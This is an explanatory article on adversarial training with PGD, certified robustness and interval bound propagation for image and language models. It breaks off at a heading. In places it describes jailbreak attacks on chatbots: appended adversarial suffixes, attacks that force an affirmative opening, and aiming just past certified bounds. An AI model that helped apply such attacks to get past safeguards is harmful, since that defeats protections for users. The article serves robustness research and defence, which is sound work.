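# Adversarial training with 100-step PGD and randomized smoothing: what each guarantees about a language model's robustness

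## What it means to guarantee a language model's robustness

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right output when someone alters its input to make it fail. Much of the early research dealt with image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Language models have a similar weakness. Swapping one word in a positive film review can make a model classify it as negative, and a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may answer it if someone adds a string of odd-looking text to the end (one form of "jailbreak").

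People use the word "guarantee" for two common defenses, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Adversarial training searches for damaging changes to the input as the model learns, and trains the model on the ones it finds. The search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input step by step to increase the model's error while keeping the input within a fixed limit. Randomized smoothing alters the input at random many times, takes a vote over the model's answers, and uses the vote to prove that small changes to the input cannot alter the outcome.

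### Four ways to alter a sentence

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model maps each token to a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and computes its output from these vectors. A classifier outputs a score for each label, while a text generator outputs a score for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

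So an attacker can change the text or the numbers. The table shows both kinds of change for a short positive review. The synonym and the typo come from Zeng et al. (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*; the suffix is invented.

| Alteration | Result | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | A worthwhile way to spend two hours. | |
| Synonym swap | A worthwhile way to expend two hours. | One word |
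| Typo | A w0rthwhile way to spend two hours. | One character (a zero for an "o") |
| Appended suffix | A worthwhile way to spend two hours. == regard tiles }; similarly | Several extra tokens at the end |
| Embedding shift | A worthwhile way to spend two hours. | Nothing visible; the numbers behind each token move a little |

Unlike the other perturbations, an embedding shift can't be typed by a user. A shifted embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary, so the attack requires access to the model's internals. Researchers use it anyway because PGD requires inputs that can be changed by small amounts, and tokens are discrete.

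The shifts that people train language models against are clearly much larger than the shifts they can prove harmless. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, against a ten-step PGD attack that could move each token's embedding by 5 to 10% of the average embedding's length. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) reports the largest shift that its verification method could cover in a small salary-prediction model. For one sentence, it was about 0.0009, in a model whose embedding values run from roughly −1.7 to 1.7. These figures come from different models and use different measures, so the ratio between them means little.

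### The perturbation set and the robustness condition

A claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies which changes to the input count. For an input x, the perturbation set B(x) contains x itself and every changed version of x that an attacker is allowed to use.

One way to specify which changes a guarantee covers is to list the allowed replacements for each word. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give the word at position i a set S(x, i) of similar words, so that "best" may become "better" and "films" may become "movies". B(x) is the set of all sentences formed by choosing one word from each S(x, i). Because every word can change at once, fifty words with four options each give about 10^30 sentences. The film reviews in their experiments had a median of 10^31 variants per review and a maximum of 10^271, too many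 to test one by one.

The other way to define B(x) is to include everything within distance d of x. For text, the Hamming distance counts replaced positions, and the edit distance counts insertions, deletions and replacements. For embeddings, the usual measure is the straight-line length of the shift (the ℓ2 norm). Work on images often limits the largest change to any single number instead (the ℓ∞ norm).

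The size of an edit depends on the unit used to measure it. The typo in the table is one edit in characters, but a tokenizer may well cut "w0rthwhile" into several pieces, which makes it a larger edit in tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that even an extra space between a prompt and an adversarial suffix can change how the tokenizer cuts the text. When they stopped ensuring that their attack and the target model used the same cuts, the attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3%.

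The right answer may also change within the set. Replacing "good" with "bad" is a Hamming distance of one, so a limit on distance alone allows it, even though the model should change its verdict. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by allowing a word to be replaced only by close neighbors in a space of word meanings where opposites lie far apart, and by rejecting swaps that made the sentence too implausible.

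With a perturbation set in hand, the robustness condition for a classifier F is short. If y is the correct label of x, then F is robust at x when

F(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).

Robustness is often easier to express in terms of scores. Let m(x′) be the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the wrong labels. The classifier is robust at x exactly when the smallest value of m(x′) over B(x) is above zero. A certificate is a proof that this holds. Computing that smallest value exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, and exact methods can take exponential time (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). Practical methods therefore compute bounds on it instead.

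### What has to be fixed for generated text

The condition above assumes a correct label, which a chatbot's reply does not have. Requiring the reply to stay word for word the same would be far too strict. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which is about tampered training data rather than tampered prompts, points out that the notion of stability used for classifiers counts any token other than the original as harmful, even when the new reply is fine. A single changed token can also affect every token after it. The paper instead proposes defining a set of harmful outputs in advance and proving that the attacker cannot push the output into that set.

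For prompts, the equivalent step is to pick a yes-or-no question about the model's behavior. Chen and colleagues describe three candidates:

- **Does a safety detector still flag the prompt?** The detector is a separate classifier that scores how harmful a prompt is. This brings the problem back to ordinary classification, and it is what they certify in their experiments. The certificate covers the detector's verdict and not the chatbot's reply.
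- **Does the model avoid opening with "sure"?** Many jailbreak attacks work by forcing that first word. A proof that it cannot appear defeats those attacks and does nothing against an attack that aims for a different opening.
- **Does a judge rate the reply as safe?** This comes closest to what people care about, and the judge could just as well check code or mathematics. But the certificate inherits every mistake the judge makes, and Chen and colleagues warn that useful certificates of this kind may be hard to get in practice.

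Smoothing makes the output random, so the robustness condition has to use a probability. Let g(x′) be the probability that the judge accepts the reply to x′. The system is robust at x if g(x′) ≥ τ for every x′ in B(x), where τ is a threshold that someone must choose. Even a high τ can give weak protection against repeated attempts. If τ is 0.9 and an attacker can draw twenty independent replies, the certificate allows up to an 88% chance that at least one is unsafe (1 − 0.9^20).

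### Bounds from two sides

Suppose researchers run their strongest attacks on a model's 100 test inputs and break 40, counting any that the model gets wrong without an attack. Separately, a proof shows that no allowed attack can break 25 of the inputs. The model is then robust on at least 25 of the inputs and at most 60.

The 40 are settled, since one successful attack is enough to disprove robustness at that input. The 25 are settled too, because no attack inside the perturbation set can succeed there, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. That leaves 35 inputs that no attack has broken and no proof has covered. All of them might be robust, or none. True robust accuracy, the share of inputs at which the condition really holds, therefore lies between 25% and 60%:

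certified accuracy (25%) ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robustness (60%).

The 60% is an upper limit on the share of inputs on which the model resists attack, and a better attack can only lower it. A better proof can only raise the 25%. Papers that report only the 60% can easily leave the impression that it is the actual share.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made PGD training standard, includes an example of stronger attacks lowering the upper bound on a model's robustness. Its classifier of handwritten digits kept 93.2% accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack. The same classifier kept 91.8% against a 100-step attack, and 89.3% when the 100-step attack could start over from 20 different random points.

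In language models the movement can be much bigger. Chen and colleagues built a stronger suffix attack and ran it on 50 harmful prompts against three chatbots with various defenses. Defenses without randomness, such as a filter for strange-looking text or an added safety reminder, ended at between 0% and 2% robustness. Defenses that randomly alter the prompt still scored between 62% and 88%, but Chen and colleagues expect their true robustness to be quite low, because the attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to append an instruction that changes what the prompt asks for. They attribute the high scores to randomness obstructing the search for a bad suffix without removing the bad suffixes. This is probably the best argument for wanting a lower bound as well.

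Lower bounds can understate a model's robustness. Jia and colleagues note that a model may be robust at an input even when their method fails to prove it, because the method overestimates the harm that perturbations can do. Many certificates also come with a certified radius, the largest change that the proof covers for that input, but the true safe distance may be larger. A certificate guarantees nothing about changes outside the perturbation set. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for people who write standards for general-purpose AI, lists certificates as a possible source of risk, since an attacker who knows where the certified region ends can aim just beyond it.

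Upper and lower bounds swap when a paper discusses loss (the model's error) instead of robustness, because a lower bound on loss is an upper bound on robustness. PGD finds a bad input, not necessarily the worst one, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training works with an upper bound on that loss.

### "Certified adversarial training with 100-step PGD"

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a language-model method that uses exactly "adversarial training with 100-step PGD", although the phrase sounds like the name of a known method. The number 100 is also a bit suspicious. Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps on digits and 7 on small color photographs, and they used 100-step PGD to test the finished model. One reason to keep the number low in training is the computation required. *FreeLB* (2019), a paper on more efficient adversarial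 training for language models, points out that PGD with K steps needs K forward and backward passes through the network, where an ordinary update needs one. With 100 steps, each update would take roughly 100 times as much computation.

The online guide *Certified Adversarial Training* uses its title term for training on verified bounds instead of PGD examples. By that definition, "certified adversarial training with 100-step PGD" is close to a contradiction. Someone who uses the full phrase could reasonably mean any of three things.

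Ordinary PGD training does not certify robustness, although it is loosely called certified. Mądry and colleagues wrote of "guaranteed" robustness, reasoning correctly that no allowed attack succeeds if the worst-case loss over the perturbation set is small enough. But PGD only estimates the worst case, and they conceded that it might miss isolated points with a much higher loss. Adversarial training does come with a certificate in the special case of smooth losses and moderate perturbations, as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Their guarantee bounds the average loss over a whole population of inputs, but does not prove that the answer to one particular prompt will hold.

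**PGD combined with provable bounds.** Of the three meanings, this one best fits the words. The training loss combines examples found by PGD with bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value that each layer can produce. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) applies IBP to the first part of an image classifier and PGD to the rest, so that IBP's overestimate of the worst-case loss partly cancels PGD's underestimate. The certificate comes from a verifier that checks the trained network one input at a time, not from the combined loss.

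Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used PGD to train image classifiers that they then smoothed with random noise. They state that the adversarial training "offers no provable robustness by itself". The proof comes from the smoothing and applies to the smoothed model, not to the base model. PGD training helps by making the base model answer more consistently under noise, which allows the proof to cover larger changes to the input. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for language models. They tune a model to cope with noisy inputs and then certify it by randomly removing parts of the prompt. Their noise acts on the text itself because the Gaussian noise that Salman and colleagues add to pixel values has no direct counterpart for tokens.

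## How adversarial training with 100-step PGD works, and why it gives no certificate

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training tries to lower the loss on the worst allowed version of each example. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum. If θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss and B(x) for the perturbation set, the goal is

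min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ],

where E is the average over examples x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is an attack on a fixed model, and the outer minimum is the training. In place of the exact inner maximum, training uses whatever PGD finds.

### One training update

Suppose the model classifies images, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. One update with K attack steps goes like this:

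1. Take a training example x and pick a random point x₀ in B(x).
2. Run the model on x₀ to get the loss (a forward pass). Then work back through the network to find out, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss (a backward pass, which yields the gradient).
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step size α in the direction that increases the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, so a pixel with little influence moves as far as a pixel with a lot.
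4. Project the result back into B(x) by trimming any change larger than ε and any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the input has moved K times.
6. Run one more forward and backward pass on the final point, with the original label, and use this gradient to update the model's weights.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) ),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input and Π is the projection. A pixel with an original value of 0.50, for example, may range from 0.20 to 0.80. If it starts at 0.78 and the gradient keeps pushing it up in steps of 0.01, it reaches 0.80 after two steps and stays there, because the projection undoes every further move. For language models, the same loop moves embeddings instead of pixels.

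Step 6 treats the final point as the worst point in the set. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses by showing that the gradient at a true maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, since common network layers have kinks and PGD only finds approximate maxima. They rely instead on the observation that the loss on PGD's examples fell steadily during training. This shows that the model improved at the points PGD finds, but the loss at any worse point PGD misses may not have fallen.

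### Radius, step size, restarts and cost

The radius ε determines which inputs the threat model includes. Robustness can end abruptly outside that radius. For example, Mądry and colleagues saw the accuracy of their digit classifier drop sharply just beyond the radius used in training.

The step size and the number of steps limit how far PGD can move from its starting point. Forty steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by up to 0.4, which is enough to go from the original image to the edge of a 0.3 radius, but crossing from one edge to the other takes 60 steps. Larger steps cover more distance but can jump over a narrow peak in the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's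 strength. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the radius. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

A restart repeats the search from a new random point, and the tester keeps the most damaging result. Restarts matter mostly in testing. During training, each example gets a new random start every time it is used, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting within an update.

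A weight update with K attack steps takes about K + 1 pairs of forward and backward passes, one for each step and one for the update itself. That is 8 pairs for 7 steps and 101 for 100 steps, or nearly 13 times as many. *TAET* (2025), a paper on adversarial training with rare classes, reports times that fit this pattern. One pass over the training data took 54 seconds with 5 steps, 85 with 10, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40, which is about 6 seconds per step plus a fixed 23 seconds. At that rate, 100 steps would take almost 11 minutes, compared with just over one minute for 7 steps.

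### The experiments that made PGD standard

Mądry and colleagues trained one network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a radius of 0.3. They trained another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with 7 steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The table shows each network's accuracy under different attacks.

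| Attack used in the test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One large step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | |

Adversarial training clearly helped. The same digit network, trained in the ordinary way, fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% against an attack that took a single large step. Restarts lowered accuracy more than extra steps did, but the comparison isn't quite fair, since 20 searches of 40 steps take eight times as much computation as one search of 100.

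Two of their training runs failed. When they trained against a single large step instead of PGD, the network learned to classify the narrow set of examples that this attack produces but had no robustness to PGD. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class.

### What more training steps buy

Increasing the number of PGD steps in training from one or two to about ten makes a big difference, but adding more seems to help little. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) offers a partial explanation. It measures how far the loss around a training image is from linear. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with one or two PGD steps had a very nonlinear loss surface, which a short search follows poorly. With four or more steps, the departure from linearity was about a hundred times smaller.

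The gains shrink quickly after that. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which also uses CIFAR-10, going from 4 to 8 training steps raised accuracy under attack by 2.59 percentage points, going from 8 to 10 added 0.75, and going from 10 to 16 added 0.51. The gain per extra step fell from about 0.65 points to less than 0.1. *TAET* found that robustness peaked at about 30 steps, but it recommends 10 as the better compromise.

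Longer searches can also hurt accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) varies how many extra steps the search may take after it first fools the model. Beyond about two extra steps, accuracy under attack stopped improving while accuracy on unaltered inputs kept falling.

The ten-step rule has exceptions. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) compares several training strategies with between 5 and 30 steps and tests the resulting networks with a 2,000-step attack. The effect of cutting the training steps from 30 to 20 ranged from a 7.3-point loss in accuracy under attack to a 0.5-point gain, depending on the strategy. With 5 steps, two of the strategies produced networks with almost no robustness, while others lost very little.

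These comparisons all use image models and fewer than 100 PGD steps in training. They suggest that training with 100 steps would take far more compute than training with 10, for a small improvement at best.

### Stronger tests and lower scores

Adding attack steps to a test takes less compute than adding them to training, and it often lowers the robustness score. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records the step at which each input first fails during a 20-step attack. In an ordinary model, most inputs failed at the first step. In a moderately robust model, some failed early and others held out for many steps, so a shorter test would have counted the inputs that failed late as robust. The average loss curves of the adversarially trained models looked similar even though the models differed.

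*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) shows how large the effect can be for a CIFAR-10 network trained without PGD. The network's accuracy was 49.73% against 20-step PGD, 42.36% against 100 steps and 40.94% against 1,000. Increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps removed most of the overestimate, but accuracy fell another 1.42 points by 1,000 steps.

More PGD steps don't help when the gradient is zero. PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, which is almost flat when a model is extremely confident, so the computed gradient can round to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% accuracy against their 100-step search on cross-entropy. When they switched to a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores, and ran a separate 100-step search toward each of nine wrong labels, accuracy fell to 41.16%. In another network, the same switch reduced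 accuracy from 89.48% to zero.

They then combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack, and ran it on 49 published models. All but one scored lower than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The scores of the networks from Mądry's group fell much less than most, from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST and from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10.

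In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) had already attacked the same MNIST network with a much longer search. Its published score of 89.62% came from 100 steps and 50 restarts. They lowered it to 89.03% with the same number of steps and restarts but better settings, and to 88.21% with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, 360 times as much computation. The true figure is probably close to this, since very different attacks end up near 88%, but this is inferred from the failure of those attacks to lower the score further, and such inferences have been wrong before. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defenses, describes a model with a reported score of 52.4%. AutoAttack found a much lower figure, and even that was too high. One of its four attacks, which tries random changes without using gradients, lowered the score by more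 than 10 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks had reached.

### When a small loss would be a guarantee

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss rules out every allowed attack. For cross-entropy, we can say exactly how small the loss must be. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If the loss is below 0.693 (the logarithm of 2), that probability is above one half, so no other label can be as probable. A proof that the loss stays below 0.693 everywhere in B(x) would therefore be a certificate for x.

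PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it cannot prove that a model is robust. If PGD ends at a loss of 0.2, the maximum could be 0.2 or 20. PGD climbs until no small move raises the loss, so at best it reaches a local maximum, and a higher one may lie elsewhere in the set of allowed perturbations.

Mądry and colleagues had evidence that this rarely matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is decent evidence about how gradient attacks behave, but much weaker evidence about attacks that work differently.

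In some special cases, a failed search would prove that no failing input exists in the perturbation set. If the loss had a single peak, a search that reached it would have found the worst case. Gowal and colleagues prove a related result for models that are exactly linear over a convex perturbation set (one without holes or dents). Their method runs one search per wrong label, each aimed at raising that label's score above the correct label's, and these searches are certain to find the worst point. Ordinary PGD can miss failing inputs even when the model is linear. In a million trials on random linear classifiers with three labels, PGD with two random starts found a failing input in only 96.16% of the cases where one existed.

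Adversarially trained networks are often close to linear around their training examples, which helps explain why PGD works well on them. But this near-linearity is measured only at sampled points, and a certificate would need a proof that covers the whole set of allowed perturbations.

### A peak that the search never meets

A one-dimensional example shows how PGD can miss an input that makes the model fail. Suppose the input is a single number, originally 0, that an attacker may move anywhere from −1 to 1, and the model fails wherever the loss is above 1. The loss has a narrow peak between −1 and −0.9, rising from 0 to 2 at −0.95 and dropping back to 0. From −0.9 it climbs slowly to 0.6 at 0.5, then declines a little. The model is not robust, and every failing input lies inside the narrow peak.

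PGD starts at 0 with a step size of 0.01. The loss increases to the right, so the search reaches 0.5 after 50 steps and then moves back and forth around it. The highest loss it has found is 0.6 after 100 steps, and still 0.6 after a million.

A search from a random start also misses the failing peak unless it starts between −1 and −0.9, where the slope leads up to that peak. That stretch has length 0.1 in an interval of length 2, so a search from one uniform random start finds the peak with probability 5%. With twenty independent starts, the probability that at least one search finds it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A single search of 2,000 steps takes as much computation as twenty searches of 100 steps but still has only a 5% chance.

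The step size matters too. With steps of 0.2, a search that starts at −0.91 is in the correct stretch, and the slope points left, as it should. But the step overshoots, and the projection puts the search at −1. The next step takes it to −0.8, and from there it moves toward the harmless maximum.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) state in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that the success rate of PGD with one random start equals the share of the perturbation set from which PGD reaches a failing input. Nobody knows this share in advance. If none of 100,000 random starts reaches a failing input, one can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3 in 100,000, but it need not be zero. In many dimensions, a region can also be wide and still fill almost none of the perturbation set. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a box that covers 90% of the allowed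 range of every pixel fills only about one part in 10^36 of the set.

A proof requires knowing something about the points that the search never visits. Suppose we had proved that the loss in the one-dimensional example never changes faster than 40 per unit, the slope of the narrow peak. With 100 evenly spaced checks, every point would lie within 0.01 of a check, so its loss could be at most 0.4 higher than the loss at that check. If every check came out at 0.6 or lower, the model could not fail anywhere. In this example, one of the checks would find the peak. With 784 pixels, the same grid would need 100^784 checks, so practical verifiers instead calculate bounds through the network's layers.

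### Misses in real networks

PGD misses failures in real networks as well. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes an image of an eight that a network still classified correctly after PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts. An exact solver, which covers every input in the perturbation set, found one that the network classified as a two. That input lay in a corner of the set. PGD's steps were too large to settle there, and over much of the set the gradient pointed elsewhere.

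*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) reports that a different search method found changes that made the model fail on 30% of the digits for which PGD had found none.

Tjeng and colleagues most directly tested whether training with many PGD steps guarantees robustness. They trained a small MNIST network with 200 PGD steps per update, twice as many as in 100-step PGD. At a radius of 0.1, PGD could make the network fail on 9.03% of the test digits. Their exact solver found that the true figure was 9.74%, so PGD had missed about 70 of the 10,000 digits. The PGD result was a close estimate, but the proof for the remaining 90.26% came entirely from the solver, which needed about ten hours for a network with only 400 hidden units.

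PGD missed more failures in other networks. On one that Tjeng and colleagues trained by another method and attacked at a radius of 0.4, PGD found failures for 39.22% of the digits, but the true figure was 48.98%. It was most likely to miss a failure when the nearest failing input was close to the edge of the perturbation set. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose failures are mostly near the edge, so that it looks robust to PGD but is still vulnerable.

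Exact solvers can also run out of time, and networks trained with PGD are often hard for them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* reports an MNIST network trained with PGD that had an error rate of 3.73% against a PGD attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts at a radius of 0.3. Within the time limit, the verifier could not prove any upper bound on the error rate below 100%. A network trained on interval bounds had an error rate of 6.12% against the same attack, but the verifier proved that no attack within the radius could raise it above 8.05%.

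## Training that combines PGD with provable bounds

PGD checks a model's margin m (the correct label's score minus the highest wrong score) one point at a time. A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set, and a bound above zero is a certificate. Several training methods use both, so that the network is accurate and a verifier can still certify its predictions. Their experiments use image classifiers, usually a seven-layer convolutional network called CNN7 with just over 10 million parameters, and the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed radius.

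### Interval bound propagation, layer by layer

IBP computes sound lower bounds on the differences between the correct score and each wrong score, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines it. "Sound" means that the true value never falls below the bound. The method tracks a range for every number in the network:

1. Write the range of each input number as a center c and a radius r.
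2. At a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, the new center is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed.
3. At a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, apply the ReLU to both ends of the range.
4. At the last layer, compute the range of the correct score minus each wrong score. If every lower end is above zero, the input has a certificate.

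The bound is often too pessimistic, because separate ranges do not record which values can occur together. Suppose the input is a single number x between −0.2 and 0.2, and the margin is

m(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(1 + x) − ReLU(1 + x/2).

Both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout, so m(x) simplifies to 0.2 + x/2. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = −0.2. PGD finds this point easily because the margin shrinks steadily as x decreases, and the projection stops the search at −0.2.

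IBP gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the first ReLU and 0.9 to 1.1 for the second. Combining the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second gives a lower bound of 0.2 + 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.1. The model is robust, but IBP cannot certify it because the bound combines two values that no single input can produce. The first ReLU equals 0.8 only at x = −0.2, and the second equals 1.1 only at x = 0.2.

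In a deep network these errors multiply. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers widen the ranges by a factor of 10 to 100. ReLUs shrink them again, but not by enough to compensate unless the network was trained on IBP bounds.

### Tighter verification after training

Better verifiers track how values depend on each other. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks the main methods by speed and precision. IBP is the fastest and loosest. DeepPoly encloses each ReLU between straight lines and traces the resulting formulas back to the input. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of those lines to tighten the bound, which takes longer. In the example, any method that keeps the formula 0.2 + x/2 gets the exact minimum of 0.1 and certifies the input.

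All of these verifiers are incomplete, so they can fail to verify an input that is robust. Given enough time, branch-and-bound removes this limitation by splitting a problem it cannot settle into smaller ones. If we cut the example's interval into four equal pieces, even plain IBP gives lower bounds of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, so the model is robust on the whole interval. Splitting the input this way would not work for a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input numbers. Verifiers for images therefore split on individual ReLUs, treating negative and positive inputs to the ReLU as separate cases.

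PGD-trained networks are hard to verify mainly because they have many unstable ReLUs, whose input range includes both signs. Only these ReLUs need to be split into on and off cases, but twenty of them already have about a million combinations. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2 (on the 0 to 255 pixel scale), Müller and colleagues counted 65.5% of ReLUs as unstable in a PGD-trained network and 1.18% in an IBP-trained one. They used IBP's ranges for the count, which exaggerates instability, but the difference is very large.

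Verifiers can sometimes certify PGD-trained networks on some images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gave a branch-and-bound verifier up to 600 seconds per image on four such networks. For CIFAR-10, it certified 1.2% of the first 500 images at radius 2 and none at radius 8. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, it certified 17.4% at radius 1. It certified none for the fourth network, which was trained on a version of ImageNet shrunk to the same image size. The CIFAR-10 network at radius 2 kept 73.26% accuracy against AutoAttack, so for most images the attack failed but the verifier could not prove robustness.

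### Why training on IBP bounds alone costs accuracy

One remedy is to train on the bound itself. With two labels, cross-entropy is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^−m), which falls as the margin m grows. In the example, the true worst margin of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.644, and IBP's lower bound of −0.1 gives 0.744. IBP training would reduce the loss of 0.744, although no allowed input produces a loss that high.

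One way to lower it is to make the ranges more exact, but this severely restricts the weights. In the example, x affects the margin with strength 1 through one ReLU and −1/2 through the other. The true effect is the sum, 1/2, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 3/2. The two agree only when no paths cancel. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that IBP is exact for a network of two linear layers only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. If the combined weights form a d × d table and no path has zero weight, only 2d − 1 of the table's d² signs can be chosen freely. For d = 10, that is 19 out of 100.

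They also measured how close IBP's ranges come to the exact ones in ReLU networks. IBP training made the two nearly equal but lowered ordinary accuracy. A network can be robust without such close agreement, so IBP training probably restricts a network more than a good verifier requires.

Training on tighter bounds than IBP's has usually worked worse. The reason, according to earlier work that Melis and colleagues cite, is that tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change, which makes them hard to minimize by gradient steps. The more successful approach keeps IBP and reduces its influence by adding PGD.

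### Three ways to put PGD inside certified training

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small part of the perturbation set. PGD finds a damaging input, and SABR places a small box around it, shifting the box if necessary to keep it within the allowed changes. IBP then bounds the loss over that box. The box's radius is a fraction λ of the full radius, so λ = 0 is ordinary PGD training and λ = 1 is ordinary IBP training. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives a box from −0.2 to 0. IBP's lower bound on the margin over this box is 0, which gives a loss of 0.693.

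A small box leaves most of the perturbation set unchecked. With λ = 0.1 and 3,072 input values, the box fills only 1/10^3072 of the set's volume. Müller and colleagues state that SABR generally does not give a sound bound on the worst-case loss. They assume that a small box around a damaging input is a good enough substitute for the full set during training.

TAPS, from Mao and colleagues, uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. IBP produces a box of possible intermediate values, and PGD searches that box separately for each wrong label. IBP overestimates because the box may contain combinations of values that no image can produce.

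The early layers determine the edges of the box, so training the two halves together requires a gradient for how PGD's final point moves when an edge moves. That gradient is not well defined, so TAPS uses a substitute. An edge receives the full gradient if the point lies on it, and its share falls to zero as the point approaches the middle of the box.

MTL-IBP is the simplest of the three. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, train on a weighted sum:

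loss = (1 − α) · PGD loss + α · IBP loss.

With α = 0.5, the example gives (0.644 + 0.744)/2 = 0.694. The table compares the losses for all the methods.

| Training method | What it does in the example | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Evaluates the point −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| SABR, λ = 0.5 | Bounds the margin from −0.2 to 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | Averages the PGD and IBP losses | | 0.694 |
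| TAPS, divided after the ReLUs | Searches the box of ReLU outputs | −0.1 | 0.744 |
| IBP | Bounds the margin from −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.744 |

TAPS does no better than IBP here because the part of the network after the ReLUs is linear, so PGD finds the worst corner of the box, which no input can reach. In a deeper network, TAPS's result would usually fall between those of PGD and IBP.

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses "expressive" if changing one setting moves it continuously from the PGD loss to the IBP loss. They also tried averaging the margins and multiplying powers of the two losses. With careful tuning, both variants performed about as well as MTL-IBP and SABR, which suggests that the exact formula matters less than choosing the right balance. On CIFAR-10, the best α for MTL-IBP was between 0.001 and 0.01 at radius 2 and about 0.5 at radius 8.

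### The proof comes from the verifier

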